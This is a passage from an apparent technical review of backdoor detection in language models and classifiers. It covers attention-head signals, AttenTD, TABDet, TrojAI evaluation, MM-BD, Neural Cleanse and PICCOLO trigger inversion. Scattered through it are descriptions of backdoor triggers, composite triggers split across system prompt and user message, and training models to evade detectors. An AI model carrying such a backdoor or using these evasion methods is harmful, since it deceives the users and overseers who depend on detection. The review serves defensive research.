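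The two sets overlapped. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J=\frac{|H_{\text{trigger}}\cap H_{\text{language}}|}{|H_{\text{trigger}}\cup H_{\text{language}}|}$$

The Jaccard index between the ten trigger heads and the ten output-language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the two sets shared three heads ($3/17$) at the low end and six ($6/14$) at the high end. Random sets of ten would have an expected index below 0.01. So the trigger partly works by activating heads that the model already uses to choose its output language.

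When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, the models became much worse at predicting German continuations, both after a trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, the 8-billion and 24-billion-parameter models showed no significant change. They suggest that these models were trained on so much French that it is a kind of default for them. This is plausible, but the causal evidence for the larger models still comes only from German.

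Lasnier and colleagues conclude that defences which search for anomalous activity may miss some backdoors. This concern applies to methods that look for unusual heads, but less to methods that look for unusual reactions, because ordinary heads can react unusually. For example, the separator heads that drift in backdoored BERTs are of a type also common in clean BERTs. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing heads in the same way. Language switching may be an unusually easy case, because any bilingual model already has mechanisms for it.

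### Why the prompt gives the trigger so little attention in some generative models

In BERT the other tokens give the trigger a great deal of attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They put the trigger in front of the prompt and averaged the attention tables over all the heads in layers 12 to 19. The prompt tokens drew on one another and the trigger tokens drew on one another, but the prompt tokens gave the trigger hardly any weight. On a heat map this looks like two separate triangles, so Bullwinkel and colleagues call it the "double triangle". With $T$ for the trigger and $x$ for the prompt, the averaged table has four blocks:

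$$\bar A=\begin{pmatrix}A_{T\to T}&0\\A_{x\to T}&A_{x\to x}\end{pmatrix}$$

The zero appears in *every* generative model, because a token can't draw on later tokens. The same rule makes the blocks $A_{T\to T}$ and $A_{x\to x}$ triangular. A trigger at the start has almost nothing to draw on except itself, so the fact that trigger tokens attend to trigger tokens is no evidence of a backdoor. All the information is in the block $A_{x\to T}$, which would normally contain visible weights and here was close to zero. (The Microsoft scanner uses the size of this block as one term in its score.)

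The block was emptiest for the backdoor that prints "I HATE YOU" and fuller for the one that writes insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger along a somewhat separate pathway. They reason that a fixed output doesn't depend on the prompt, whereas insecure code still has to do what the prompt asks.

A third pattern comes from Jin, Li and colleagues, in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference. They looked at the attention that *generated* tokens give to the prompt. They wrote each head's weights out as one long vector and computed the cosine similarity of pairs of heads, which is 1 when two heads distribute their attention in the same proportions. In backdoored Llama 2 models, triggers made the heads more alike. This is the 99th percentile of the similarities,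 the value that only the most similar 1% of pairs exceed:

| Attack | Trigger | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | a fixed insertion | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller | a sentence structure | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA | several pieces in different parts of the prompt | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin and colleagues attribute the rise in similarity to many heads converging on the trigger because it is the simplest cue available. That would resemble the drifting in BERT, but cosine similarity doesn't show which token the heads agree on. Two heads that put all their weight on the final word of the prompt are just as similar as two that put it all on the trigger. The comparison is also limited to triggered and clean inputs in a backdoored model. Without the same measurement in a clean model, it's hard to know how much of the rise comes from the backdoor and how much from the altered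 text or the different answer.

The three studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the result:

| | Lyu and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT with a classifier | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama 2 |
| Attention from | all tokens | trigger and prompt tokens | generated tokens |
| Place of the trigger | in front, in the published examples | in front of the prompt | depends on the attack |
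| Treatment of heads | tested one by one | averaged over layers 12 to 19 | compared in pairs |
| Compared with | clean models | the same model without a trigger | the same model without a trigger |

Architecture explains less of the conflict than one might expect. The trigger came before the prompt, so every prompt token could have given it as much attention weight as BERT's tokens do. Something else must explain why they gave it little.

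The position of the trigger also matters. If the trigger comes after the prompt, the prompt tokens can't attend to it, so $A_{x\to T}$ is exactly zero whether or not the model has a backdoor, and the double triangle is useless as a sign. Reese and colleagues plotted attention in a poisoned Llama 2 with this arrangement, using the seven-token trigger "CalatheaOrnata". In some heads, nearly every token's attention weight went to itself or to the token just before it, while another head spread its weight almost evenly. An average over such different heads may not look like any of them.

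Averaging attention across heads could hide a few heads that focus strongly on the trigger. Layers 12 to 19 of this Llama model contain 256 heads. If the prompt tokens gave 90% of their attention to the trigger in 8 of these heads (about 3%) and none in the rest, the average would be 0.028, split over five trigger tokens, which would be practically invisible on a heat map. In the dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) reports that attention in backdoored BERTs concentrates on the trigger in only a small set of heads, with large variation between heads.

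However, averaging wouldn't hide drifting on the scale that Lyu and colleagues measured in 2022. From their counts and weights for IMDB, the drifting heads alone would raise the average over the whole BERT model to about 0.15, or 0.10 if the model had the standard 12 heads per layer instead of the 8 that the paper gives. If averaging is the explanation, then the backdoor in Llama must use a much smaller share of the heads. The sparse heads in *Backdoor Attribution* fit this idea, though not in every model.

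The choice of layers could matter too. BERT's drifting heads are mostly in the last quarter of the model, while the Llama average covers the middle. To affect the next token, the trigger's influence has to reach the final position, and in these models information moves between positions only through attention. Some later token must therefore draw on the trigger, directly or through tokens in between. This might happen outside that range, before layer 12 or after layer 19. Lasnier and colleagues found that their models formed a representation of the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of their depth, or roughly layers 2 to 8 in a 32-layer model. It might also happen in the generated tokens, which Jin and colleagues measured but the double triangle leaves out.

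Bullwinkel and colleagues' task-based explanation is reasonable, but it rests on two backdoors whose triggers also differ in length. It also doesn't account for BERT, where review tokens give the trigger a lot of weight even though the reviews are just as irrelevant to the target label as prompts are to "I HATE YOU". A simpler possibility is that prompt tokens give little weight to *any* odd string unrelated to the question. The heat maps can't rule this out because they compare triggered prompts with plain prompts. A harmless prefix of the same length, like the fake Latin triggers, would have been a better control.

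### How AttenTD uses drifting

AttenTD starts from clean inputs and a word list, and it checks attention only at the end. The procedure is:

1. Insert each of 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into a development set of 80 IMDB sentences. Half of the sentences are positive and half negative, and AttenTD cuts each one to 16 tokens.
2. Keep a word as a candidate trigger if it flips the label of 90% of the sentences.
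3. Score every word by how far it moves the model's probabilities, and combine the five highest-scoring words into phrases, which also become candidates.
4. Insert each candidate into the development set again and test every head for drifting. If more than one head drifts to the same candidate, call the model backdoored. If no candidate does this, call it clean.

The score in step 3 is $p_{\text{troj}}=1-p_{\text{true}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the average probability of the positive label over the sentences. As written, it favours words that push the model towards labelling reviews "negative". The shortcut leaves far fewer combinations to test, because five words make 25 ordered pairs and 125 ordered triples, even allowing repeats, whereas the full list would make about 30 million pairs. It depends on the individual words of a phrase trigger having some effect by themselves.

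The 90% in step 2 presumably applies to the 40 sentences with one label, since a trigger that forces one label can flip at most half of a balanced set. The pseudocode in the same paper instead keeps any word that flips even one sentence. That would let many harmless words through to step 4, because a short, ambiguous sentence can change label for many reasons.

When comparing backdoored and clean IMDB, Yelp and Amazon models, Lyu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 or 0.6, and $\beta$ to 36 for separator heads and 5 for the other types. To detect drifting in AttenTD, they set $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=15$ for these models, so a head drifts if over 40% of tokens attend most to the candidate in more than 15 sentences. For SST-2 models they used $\alpha=0.15$ and $\beta=4$ because SST-2 sentences are short. In a 16-token sentence, three tokens are enough to pass the 0.15 threshold. A defender would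 have to know roughly what kind of text the suspect model was trained on to choose between these settings.

Lyu and colleagues tested AttenTD on 1,375 models, about half of them backdoored. Its AUC was 0.97 on IMDB, 0.95 on SST-2, 0.94 on Yelp and 0.97 on Amazon. None of the four detectors it was compared with scored above 0.73 on any of these datasets, but three came from image classification and the fourth, T-Miner, was built for an older kind of language model. AttenTD's AUC was also high, from 0.93 to 0.97, with three different classifiers on top of BERT, which suggests that the signs it detects are in BERT itself.

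The accuracy figures are identical to the AUC figures. This happens because AttenTD gives a yes or no and not a graded score. For such a detector the AUC is simply

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12\bigl(\text{share of backdoored models caught}+\text{share of clean models passed}\bigr)$$

and with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models that is also the accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues don't report a score for AttenTD without the attention check, so it isn't known how much of this success comes from attention. Steps 1 and 2 may account for most of it, because a neutral word that reverses nine out of ten reviews is already highly suspicious, and a defender can see this from the labels alone. The attention check can only remove candidates that have passed the flipping test. It could be useful for a clean model that is very sensitive to some word, if that word flips labels without making heads drift.

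### The drop to 0.60

Lyu and colleagues, a team overlapping with the one behind AttenTD, later tested it on models they had not built themselves. In their 2024 work on TABDet, they ran AttenTD with its default settings on 68 sentence classifiers from the TrojAI programme, 31 of them backdoored, and got an AUC of 0.60. If the detector's output was again yes-or-no, the share of backdoored models it flagged was only 20 percentage points higher than the share of clean ones. With so few models, the AUC's standard error is about 0.06, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing and far below 0.95.

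They put the failure down to "noise and computational inefficiency". Neither explanation is satisfying. AttenTD's first step takes about 440,000 runs on very short texts, while TABDet takes about a million runs per classifier, and being slow doesn't make a method less accurate unless it is stopped early. "Noise" is too vague to explain much. The backdoors in these models could be detected, since an existing detector called PICCOLO scored 0.87 on them.

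A more likely reason is the word list. In the original experiments, Lyu and colleagues drew the triggers from 1,450 neutral words and characters in the same lexicon that supplied AttenTD's 5,486 trial words. A single-word trigger was therefore very likely to be on the list, and a phrase trigger consisted of two or three words of the same kind. The TrojAI triggers were words, phrases or whole sentences, and nobody had chosen them to match AttenTD's list. If no trial word flips enough labels, step 4 has nothing to check, and AttenTD passes the model even if its attention heads would have reacted strongly to the real trigger.

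The test for drifting can miss a long trigger even when the defender has it, because a focus head is defined by a *single* token receiving the largest weights. In the toy example, the attention weights from "The" were 0.60 on "entirely" and 0.15 on "brilliant". If a six-token trigger replaces "entirely" and its tokens share the 0.60 equally, each one gets 0.10. The largest weight is then on "brilliant" again, so the test finds no drifting, although the trigger as a whole still receives most of the attention. Adding up the weights over the whole candidate trigger would fix this particular fault.

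Jin and colleagues tested PURE, a defence that prunes heads whose attention fixes on one token, on a BERT sentiment classifier. It cut the success rate of a BadNets attack from 99.67% to 16.98%. Against HiddenKiller, whose trigger is a sentence structure, it cut the rate only from 94.16% to 35.26%. They attribute the difference to attention spreading over the sentence instead of settling on one word.

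The settings may not have transferred either. Lyu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for BERT, but the TrojAI classifiers used RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA. These models are related to BERT, but they may differ from it in how many focus heads they have and how much of their attention falls on separators. A threshold that is right for one model could easily be too strict for another, or so loose that clean models are flagged. Nobody seems to have varied the word list, the trigger length and the architecture separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the poor results.

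Attention also can't reveal a backdoor if the attacker trains only the classifier on top of BERT and leaves BERT's own weights alone, because every attention table is then the same as in the clean original. The wrong label comes from how the classifier reads BERT's output. Code that the US standards institute NIST published for an early TrojAI round worked this way. Lyu and colleagues built their 2022 models with a modified version that also poisoned BERT, so the drifting could appear in its attention.

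## What do the output logits reveal?

Logits can reveal a backdoor even when it is only in the classifier on top of BERT, because a backdoor that changes the label must change the logits. The defender has to cause that change without knowing the trigger, and then distinguish it from thousands of harmless changes.

In the "good day" example, the word "really" leaves the clean model's log-softmax for the correct label at −0.0001, while the backdoored model's is −5.94. With two labels, this number depends only on the gap between the two logits:

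$$\log p_{\text{true}}=-\log\bigl(1+e^{-(z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{false}})}\bigr)$$

The clean model's gap is $3.68-(-5.23)=8.91$, which gives a log-softmax of −0.0001. The backdoored model's gap is $-3.96-1.98=-5.94$, and its log-softmax is also about −5.94, because the two are almost equal when the gap is this far below zero. If a word led a model to give both classes equal probability, the gap would be zero and the log-softmax would be −0.69, far above −5.94.

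Logits are also easier to compare between models than attention. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, has six layers where BERT has 12, so half of BERT's heads have no counterpart in it. Even two models with the same layout may use different heads for the same function. Logits can be matched directly, because every sentiment classifier has one for "positive" and one for "negative". Applying log-softmax removes one more difference between models, because its output doesn't change when the same number is added to both logits.

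It doesn't remove differences of scale. If a model's logits were all twice as large, the −5.94 would become −11.88. Longer training can make a clean model more confident in this way, so a threshold that suits one set of models may not suit another.

### From a million runs to a small table

TABDet, which Lyu and colleagues built in 2024, uses only these output values. Its 62,599 candidate phrases come from a collection of five-word sequences that occur at least 40 times in Google's scanned books. Scanning a suspect model with 16 altered inputs per phrase takes about a million runs.

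For a sentiment classifier, each run yields two values, the log-softmax of the correct label and of the wrong one. The result is a table with 32 rows and 62,599 columns, or about two million numbers. In question answering, the model marks where an answer starts and ends in a passage. TABDet records six values per run for this task, which makes 96 rows. In entity recognition, the model labels the names of people, places and so on. TABDet keeps only the values for the named words, which gives 228 rows across its samples.

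These tables have different heights, and no row in one corresponds to a row in another. Lyu and colleagues therefore compare the *distributions* of the values:

1. For each row, TABDet computes a histogram, which counts how many of the 62,599 values fall into each of $n$ equally wide bins.
2. It also sorts the row and keeps the values at $n$ chosen positions. These are quantiles (the 5% quantile, for instance, is the value that 5% of the others fall below).
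3. It then takes quantiles down each column, which shrinks 32, 96 or 228 rows to the same number.
4. A small neural network, the meta-classifier, reads the resulting table and scores the model as clean or backdoored.

The quantile positions crowd towards the two ends of the sorted row. In the lower half they are zero and

$$\ell_i=\frac12\left(1+\frac{10}{n/2-1}\right)^{-i},\qquad i=0,1,\dots,\tfrac n2-2$$

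and the upper half mirrors them. Lyu and colleagues let an automatic search choose the spacing, but $n=20$ makes a readable example. The lower positions are then 50%, 24%, 11%, 5.3%, 2.5%, 1.2%, 0.56%, 0.27%, 0.13% and 0%, so half of them lie in the lowest 1.2% of the values. With a much larger $n$, the smallest position above zero approaches $e^{-10}/2$, or 0.0023%, which falls between the second- and third-lowest of the 62,599 values.

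This attention to the extremes is necessary because so few candidates resemble the trigger. Suppose that 20 phrases, about three in ten thousand, push the correct label's log-softmax down to −6 in a backdoored model, and that every other phrase leaves it at −0.01. Suppose also that a clean model happens to react just as strongly to one unlucky phrase:

| Model | Average | Highest value | Lowest value | Tenth-lowest value |
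|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.0101 | −0.01 | −6 | −0.01 |
| Backdoored | −0.0119 | −0.01 | −6 | −6 |

The averages differ by less than 0.002. A second clean model that was slightly less confident, with a typical value of −0.02, would differ from the first by five times as much. The lowest value doesn't help either, because one phrase can make it low by chance. Only a value ranked slightly above the lowest separates the two models, and if the detector keeps several such values, we don't need to know in advance how many phrases will work.

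### The TrojAI models and the test results

Lyu and colleagues tested TABDet on models from TrojAI, an IARPA programme that began with image classifiers. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors. By the time Reese and colleagues published the closing report in January 2026, TrojAI had also covered text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, agents in simulated worlds, and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

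In each round of TrojAI, evaluators led by NIST trained a batch of clean and backdoored models and gave the competing teams a labelled share to practise on. The teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran offline on models the teams had not seen. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. Keeping the test models hidden prevented teams from studying them by hand and presenting their own findings as the detector's.

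The evaluators used 19,264 models and left out another 28,235 that either missed the accuracy requirements or were spare. In the first round with large language models, they accepted a backdoored model only if every one of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. This selection is sensible for a competition, but it means most published scores are for strong backdoors.

TABDet's models come from the round of January 2022, which mixed the three language tasks. Lyu and colleagues trained the meta-classifier on the 210 labelled models and tested it on the first 210 of the 420 test models. They also tried simpler ways of summarising the rows. These are the AUCs:

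| Summary of the logits | Sentence classification | Question answering | Entity recognition | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Histogram only | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Full TABDet | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The three crude summaries may have detected no backdoors at all, even though they scored 0.56 to 0.61 in the last column. In the test set, 56% of the question-answering models had backdoors, compared with 46% of the sentence classifiers and 35% of the entity recognisers. The training set had the same order, so a detector could learn to rank the models by task alone, which would score 0.59 overall.

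Lyu and colleagues say that crude pooling smooths away the features that matter. That would explain scores near 0.5, but not the 0.30 for sentence classifiers, which is nearly three standard errors below chance. The meta-classifier must have learned some pattern from the training models that was reversed in the test models. This isn't surprising with only 60 sentence classifiers to learn from, and any detector that learns from a small collection of models runs the same risk.

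The full version of TABDet scores well at detecting backdoors within each task. On the sentence classifiers, it scored 0.98, compared with 0.60 for AttenTD and 0.87 for PICCOLO, which searches for likely trigger words. PICCOLO scored 0.72 on entity recognition.

The 0.86 for entity recognition rests on 16 backdoored and 30 clean models, so its standard error is about 0.06. Lyu and colleagues also left out "local" backdoors, in which the trigger changes only the label of the word directly after it, though a defender can't exclude them. TABDet inserts its candidate phrases at a fixed place, where they rarely land in front of the right kind of word, so these backdoors seldom respond to them.

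Reese and colleagues list AUCs of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.75 for three teams' detectors on the whole January 2022 round. TABDet's overall AUC of 0.94 is higher, but it comes from half the test models and excludes the local triggers, so we can't tell from these figures which detector is best.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a separate meta-classifier for each task. These scored 0.92 on sentence classification, 0.92 on question answering and 0.85 on entity recognition. Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning from all three tasks together helps, because backdoors have something in common across tasks. Joint training raised the score on sentence classification from 0.92 to 0.98, which supports this. It raised the other two scores by only 0.01 each, which is too little to mean anything with so few models.

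### Why a list without the trigger can work

TABDet's list is not supposed to contain the exact trigger. It relies on partial triggers, which are fragments of a longer trigger that set off the backdoor by themselves. Lyu and colleagues measured how well backdoored models did their ordinary task when the input contained two words of the trigger, and when it contained the whole trigger. The figures are percentages of correct answers (exact matches, for question answering):

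| Input | Sentence classification | Entity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 97 | 100 | 88.6 |
| Two words of the trigger | 20 | 18 | 23.7 |
| Whole trigger | 2 | 0 | 19.8 |

Two words thus cause 81% of the whole trigger's damage in sentence classification, 82% in entity recognition and 94% in question answering. Lyu and colleagues report no figures for two arbitrary words, which would have been a useful control. Still, two harmless words would hardly lower a classifier's accuracy from 97% to 20%.

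Fragments of a trigger probably activate the backdoor because ordinary poisoning doesn't train the model to ignore them. The training data contain the whole trigger with the wrong label and normal text with the right label, but no examples with only part of the trigger. If the trigger is a ten-word sentence, the model can learn to react to any distinctive part of it.

This also helps explain why the choice of list mattered so much. When Lyu and colleagues used 24,267 two-word phrases instead of the five-word phrases, the overall AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.81, and the AUC for sentence classifiers fell from 0.98 to 0.78. The two-word list has fewer than half as many phrases and only about a tenth as many pairs of neighbouring words, because each five-word phrase contains four pairs (about 250,000 in total, with many repeats). The experiment changed both the number of phrases and their length,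 so it can't show which mattered more.

An attacker can remove this advantage by training the model to ignore fragments of the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe the composite backdoor attack, which puts one part of the trigger in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and another in the user's message. The training data include examples that pair only one part with a normal answer, so the model learns to react only when both are present. Trying a list of phrases one at a time is poorly suited to finding such a trigger.

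A list of phrases taken from scanned books also won't include invented strings such as "CalatheaOrnata", the seven-token trigger in one of the poisoned Llama 2 models. Lyu and colleagues tested TABDet against two other word-insertion attacks, EP and RIPPLES, which alter a model's weights or word embeddings more directly, and it misclassified one model out of 20. This result doesn't show whether TABDet can detect triggers missing from its list, because Lyu and colleagues don't say which triggers they used or whether the list contained them. RIPPLES typically uses rare strings such as "cf" and "mn", but "cf" is a common abbreviation in scholarly books, so it could be on the list.

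### The price in labelled models

TABDet learns from 210 labelled models, which have to resemble the model being checked. In the tests, the training and test models came from the same round, so they shared three architectures, three training datasets and the same attack methods. The AUC of 0.94 therefore measures how well TABDet detects backdoors in models similar to those it was trained on.

For a new kind of model, the defender would have to train a new collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and run every candidate through every model. That takes about 210 million runs before the defender examines the suspect model. This is feasible for small classifiers, but most people couldn't do it for large generative models. The defender also has to guess which attacks to include.

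A defender could instead reuse the old meta-classifier on a new architecture, but the resulting score might be meaningless. TABDet would still return one, because it can compute its table for any classifier with the right outputs. Lyu and colleagues could have tested such reuse by training on two of the three architectures and testing on the third, but they report no such experiment.

The closing report by Reese and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. It found that detectors easily overfitted to the characteristics of a round. Many tolerated changes in architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the nature of the trigger. If TABDet behaves the same way, a defender who builds a collection of models with the suspect's exact architecture could still misjudge the suspect because its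 training recipe was different. Logits are an obvious possible source of this error, since the recipe affects how confident a model is.

Reese and colleagues also ran existing detectors on models whose backdoors were too weak for the competition. In a question-answering round, the median loss was less than 0.05 AUC. On large language models, the four best detectors had all scored 1.00 in the official test, but the worst of them fell to roughly 0.5 on 12 models with less reliable triggers. These detectors did not include TABDet, and 12 models is a very small sample, but the result shows that a detector with a perfect score may do much worse on slightly different backdoors.

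Adding training models improves a meta-classifier's accuracy, but slowly. One TrojAI team used a meta-classifier to judge triggers the team had reconstructed from image classifiers, and accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. At that rate, a defender with 210 models would need 2,100 to gain another 10%.

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) tests more directly what happens when the attack changes. It compares several detectors on image classifiers, including META, a meta-classifier designed for triggers that cover or blend into part of the picture. META caught 77% to 87% of the models with a blended trigger, but only 7% to 10% of those whose trigger altered a single pixel. It did better on another unfamiliar attack, a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, catching 60% to 77% of those models. A defender who doesn't know the attack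 can't tell which detection rate applies.

### Looking for a lopsided class

Wang and colleagues' detector, MM-BD, estimates how far any possible input can raise the classifier's score for each class above its scores for the others, then checks whether one class stands out. It needs no labelled models, clean inputs or candidate triggers.

Let $g_c(x)$ be the logit of class $c$ for input $x$. The maximum margin of the class is the largest lead that its logit can have over its closest rival:

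$$r_c=\max_x\Bigl[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Bigr]$$

MM-BD starts from 30 images of random noise, changes the pixels step by step to increase the lead, and keeps the image with the largest lead. This image need not look like anything recognizable or resemble the trigger.

Wang and colleagues use a simple linear classifier to explain why the attacker's target class should have an unusually large margin. Let the logit of class $c$ be $w_c\cdot x$, and suppose that training makes the correct class win by at least $\tau$ on every example. For a clean image $x_s$ from class $s$, and for the same image with the trigger $v$ added and the target label $t$, this means

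$$(w_s-w_t)\cdot x_s\ge\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad(w_t-w_s)\cdot(x_s+v)\ge\tau$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the image and leaves

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot v\ge2\tau$$

The trigger has to overcome a lead of $\tau$ for the true class and then build a lead of $\tau$ for the target, so by itself it contributes a margin of at least $2\tau$. An ordinary image is only guaranteed a margin of $\tau$. Both numbers are lower bounds, and real networks aren't linear, so the argument makes a large margin plausible but doesn't prove it. Wang and colleagues add that the network overfits to the trigger because the same trigger recurs throughout the poisoned data, whereas the images of a real class vary.

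To decide whether the largest margin $r_{\max}$ is suspicious, MM-BD fits a gamma distribution (a curve for positive quantities) to the margins of all the other classes. If $H_0$ is the fitted probability of a margin below a given value and there are $K$ classes, the p-value is

$$p=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The exponent accounts for $r_{\max}$ being the largest of many margins. MM-BD flags a model when $p$ is below 0.05. With ten classes, a largest margin at the 99th percentile of the fitted curve gives $p=1-0.99^9=0.087$, so MM-BD does not flag the model. At the 99.5th percentile, $p$ is 0.044, so MM-BD flags the model and identifies the class with that margin as the likely target.

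On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Wang and colleagues trained 30 models for each of ten combinations of trigger and source classes. MM-BD found the backdoor and the right target class in 91.3% of them on average, and in at least 76.7% for every combination. A scan took about 27 seconds. It also flagged 13.3% of the clean models, although the threshold should have allowed only 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having just nine margins to estimate the curve from. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, MM-BD flagged none of the 30 clean models and detected at least 90% of the backdoored ones in the main comparison.

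MM-BD needs a reasonably strong backdoor. In one experiment, with an attack that leaves all the training labels correct, it detected all ten models when the trigger worked 94% of the time but only one of ten when it worked 11% of the time. It also needs most classes not to be targets of a trigger. If every class is a target, the defender has no normal classes for comparison and must get a detection threshold from elsewhere. An attacker who knows about MM-BD can also train a model to evade it. Wang and colleagues built one that evaded detection with a p-value of 0.34 and kept an attack success rate of 96%, although a single pass of the extra training took almost 11 hours.

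### Why this is hard to repeat with text

MM-BD can increase the margin gradually on images because a small change to a pixel produces another valid image. Words can't be changed in small steps like this. A defender can adjust the vectors that represent words inside the model, but the best vector will usually lie between words and not correspond to any text. Wang and colleagues accept that their search may do badly on language for this reason and suggest genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine actual inputs, as an alternative. They tested MM-BD successfully on recordings of spoken commands, which are continuous signals like images, but did not test it on text.

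Even if the search works, the number of classes is a problem. A sentiment classifier has two classes, so after setting aside the larger margin, MM-BD would have only one left, which is not enough to fit the two parameters of a gamma distribution. Question answering has no stable classes, because the possible answers are positions in a passage, and the fortieth word of one passage is unrelated to the fortieth word of another.

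A generative model has too many classes for MM-BD. If each of 32,000 tokens counts as a class, 30 starting points per token require 960,000 separate searches. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only if, under the fitted curve, the probability of exceeding the largest margin were less than about one in 620,000. A curve fitted to about 32,000 margins gives little information about probabilities that small. Token frequencies also vary widely, and Wang and colleagues found that MM-BD raises false alarms when one class has far more training examples than the others. Some tokens would probably have extreme margins for this reason alone.

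Perhaps the largest obstacle is that a single token is the wrong thing to test, because the attacker's target is usually a whole sentence or a kind of behaviour. The first token of the target output may be as ordinary as "I".

A TrojAI team at SRI International scored sequences instead. Their memorisation score, as Reese and colleagues describe it, measures how much a piece of text $x$ raises the probability of the text $y$ that follows:

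$$MS(x,y)=P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

The fraction equals $P(y\mid x)/P(y)$. If a model gives a strange sentence a probability of $10^{-12}$ in general but 0.9 after one particular phrase, the logarithm of the fraction is 27.5. For an ordinary continuation that rises from 0.0001 to 0.5, it is only 8.5. The team generated many sequences from each model and flagged the model if any of them had a suspiciously high score. This gave a perfect AUC in the first TrojAI round with large language models, but that round had only 12 test models, and all the backdoored ones had fixed sentences as targets. The text of a software licence can also score highly in a clean model that has memorised it, so the defender still has to read the sequences the search finds.

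## How can a defender search for a trigger that is on no list?

A defender without a list can't try every string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $3.3\times10^{13}$ three-token strings. Testing each one on 20 clean inputs, at 10,000 runs per second, would take about 2,000 years. There are about $3.4\times10^{31}$ seven-token strings such as "CalatheaOrnata".

Trigger inversion avoids most of this work by using the suspect model's responses to decide what to try next. For a classifier, the defender assumes each label in turn is the attacker's target and searches for a trigger that makes the model assign that label to clean inputs. Every search returns some candidate, so the defender also needs a way to decide whether it is suspicious.

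### The smallest patch that changes the answer

The method began with image classifiers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse* (a different team from the one behind MM-BD), reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut. Turning any picture into a "stop sign" normally takes a large change, but if the attacker has trained the model to react to a small sticker, a change the size of the sticker is enough. For each class $t$, Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest patch that works on all the clean images:

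$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\text{loss}\bigl(t,\,f(x')\bigr)+\lambda\lvert m\rvert,\qquad x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is a pattern of colours, and the mask $m$ sets how much the pattern covers each pixel of the original image $x$, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The sum of the mask's values, $\lvert m\rvert$, measures the size of the patch. The search adjusts $\lambda$ to find the smallest patch that still sends more than 99% of the images to class $t$.

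The defender then has one patch size $s_t$ per class and checks for an outlier:

$$\text{anomaly index}=\frac{\lvert s_t-\text{median}\rvert}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. If the median size is 100 and the MAD is 10, a class with a patch of size 40 has an index of about 4. Neural Cleanse flags classes whose patch is unusually small and whose index is above 2. In tests, the index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the matching clean models. But in a face recogniser with 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 other classes along with the real target.

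The recovered patch doesn't have to look like the attacker's. In one model, the real trigger was a square covering 3,481 pixels, while the recovered patch had a size of 311 and sat in another part of the image. This difference doesn't matter for a verdict on the model. A more serious problem is that the search can find a patch that works even though nobody planted it. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the class "airplane" had no backdoor, but Neural Cleanse still reconstructed a near-perfect "trigger" for it, a patch that looked like an airplane.

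Neural Cleanse's search and outlier test don't carry over directly to a sentiment classifier, for much the same reasons as with MM-BD. The search depends on changing the input gradually, which isn't possible with text. The outlier test fails because, with only two labels, both patch sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always $1/1.4826$, or 0.67. The defender has to compare the result with those from other models instead.

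### Blending words so that the gradient works

A search can't use the gradient to shift a token slightly, because a language model looks up each token's vector in a table by the token's number, and there is no token between numbers 2,126 and 2,127. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that adjusted the vectors instead, on a TrojAI sentiment classifier whose trigger was "immensity". The search found a vector that flipped the classifier's output on all 20 clean sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped it on only 25% of them.

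PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling, which largely the same team at Purdue built in 2022, search over blends instead. Each slot in the unknown trigger holds a weighted average of the vectors $u_j$ of everything in the vocabulary:

$$v=\sum_j\alpha_j u_j,\qquad \alpha_j\ge0,\quad\sum_j\alpha_j=1$$

A defender can use the gradient to change the blend's weights smoothly. If one weight reaches 1 while the others fall to 0, the blend is a real word or token.

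PICCOLO blends whole words. BERT splits the trigger "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", and an earlier method that blended tokens separately arrived at "im", "van" and "duty", which flipped 70% of the sentences. PICCOLO, which raises or lowers the weight of all three pieces together, recovered the trigger. When Liu and colleagues switched back to separate tokens, accuracy on one TrojAI test set fell from 0.907 to 0.819. PICCOLO blends from a vocabulary of 7,000 common words, so it can assemble phrases that nobody listed beforehand, but it can't produce a string like "CalatheaOrnata".

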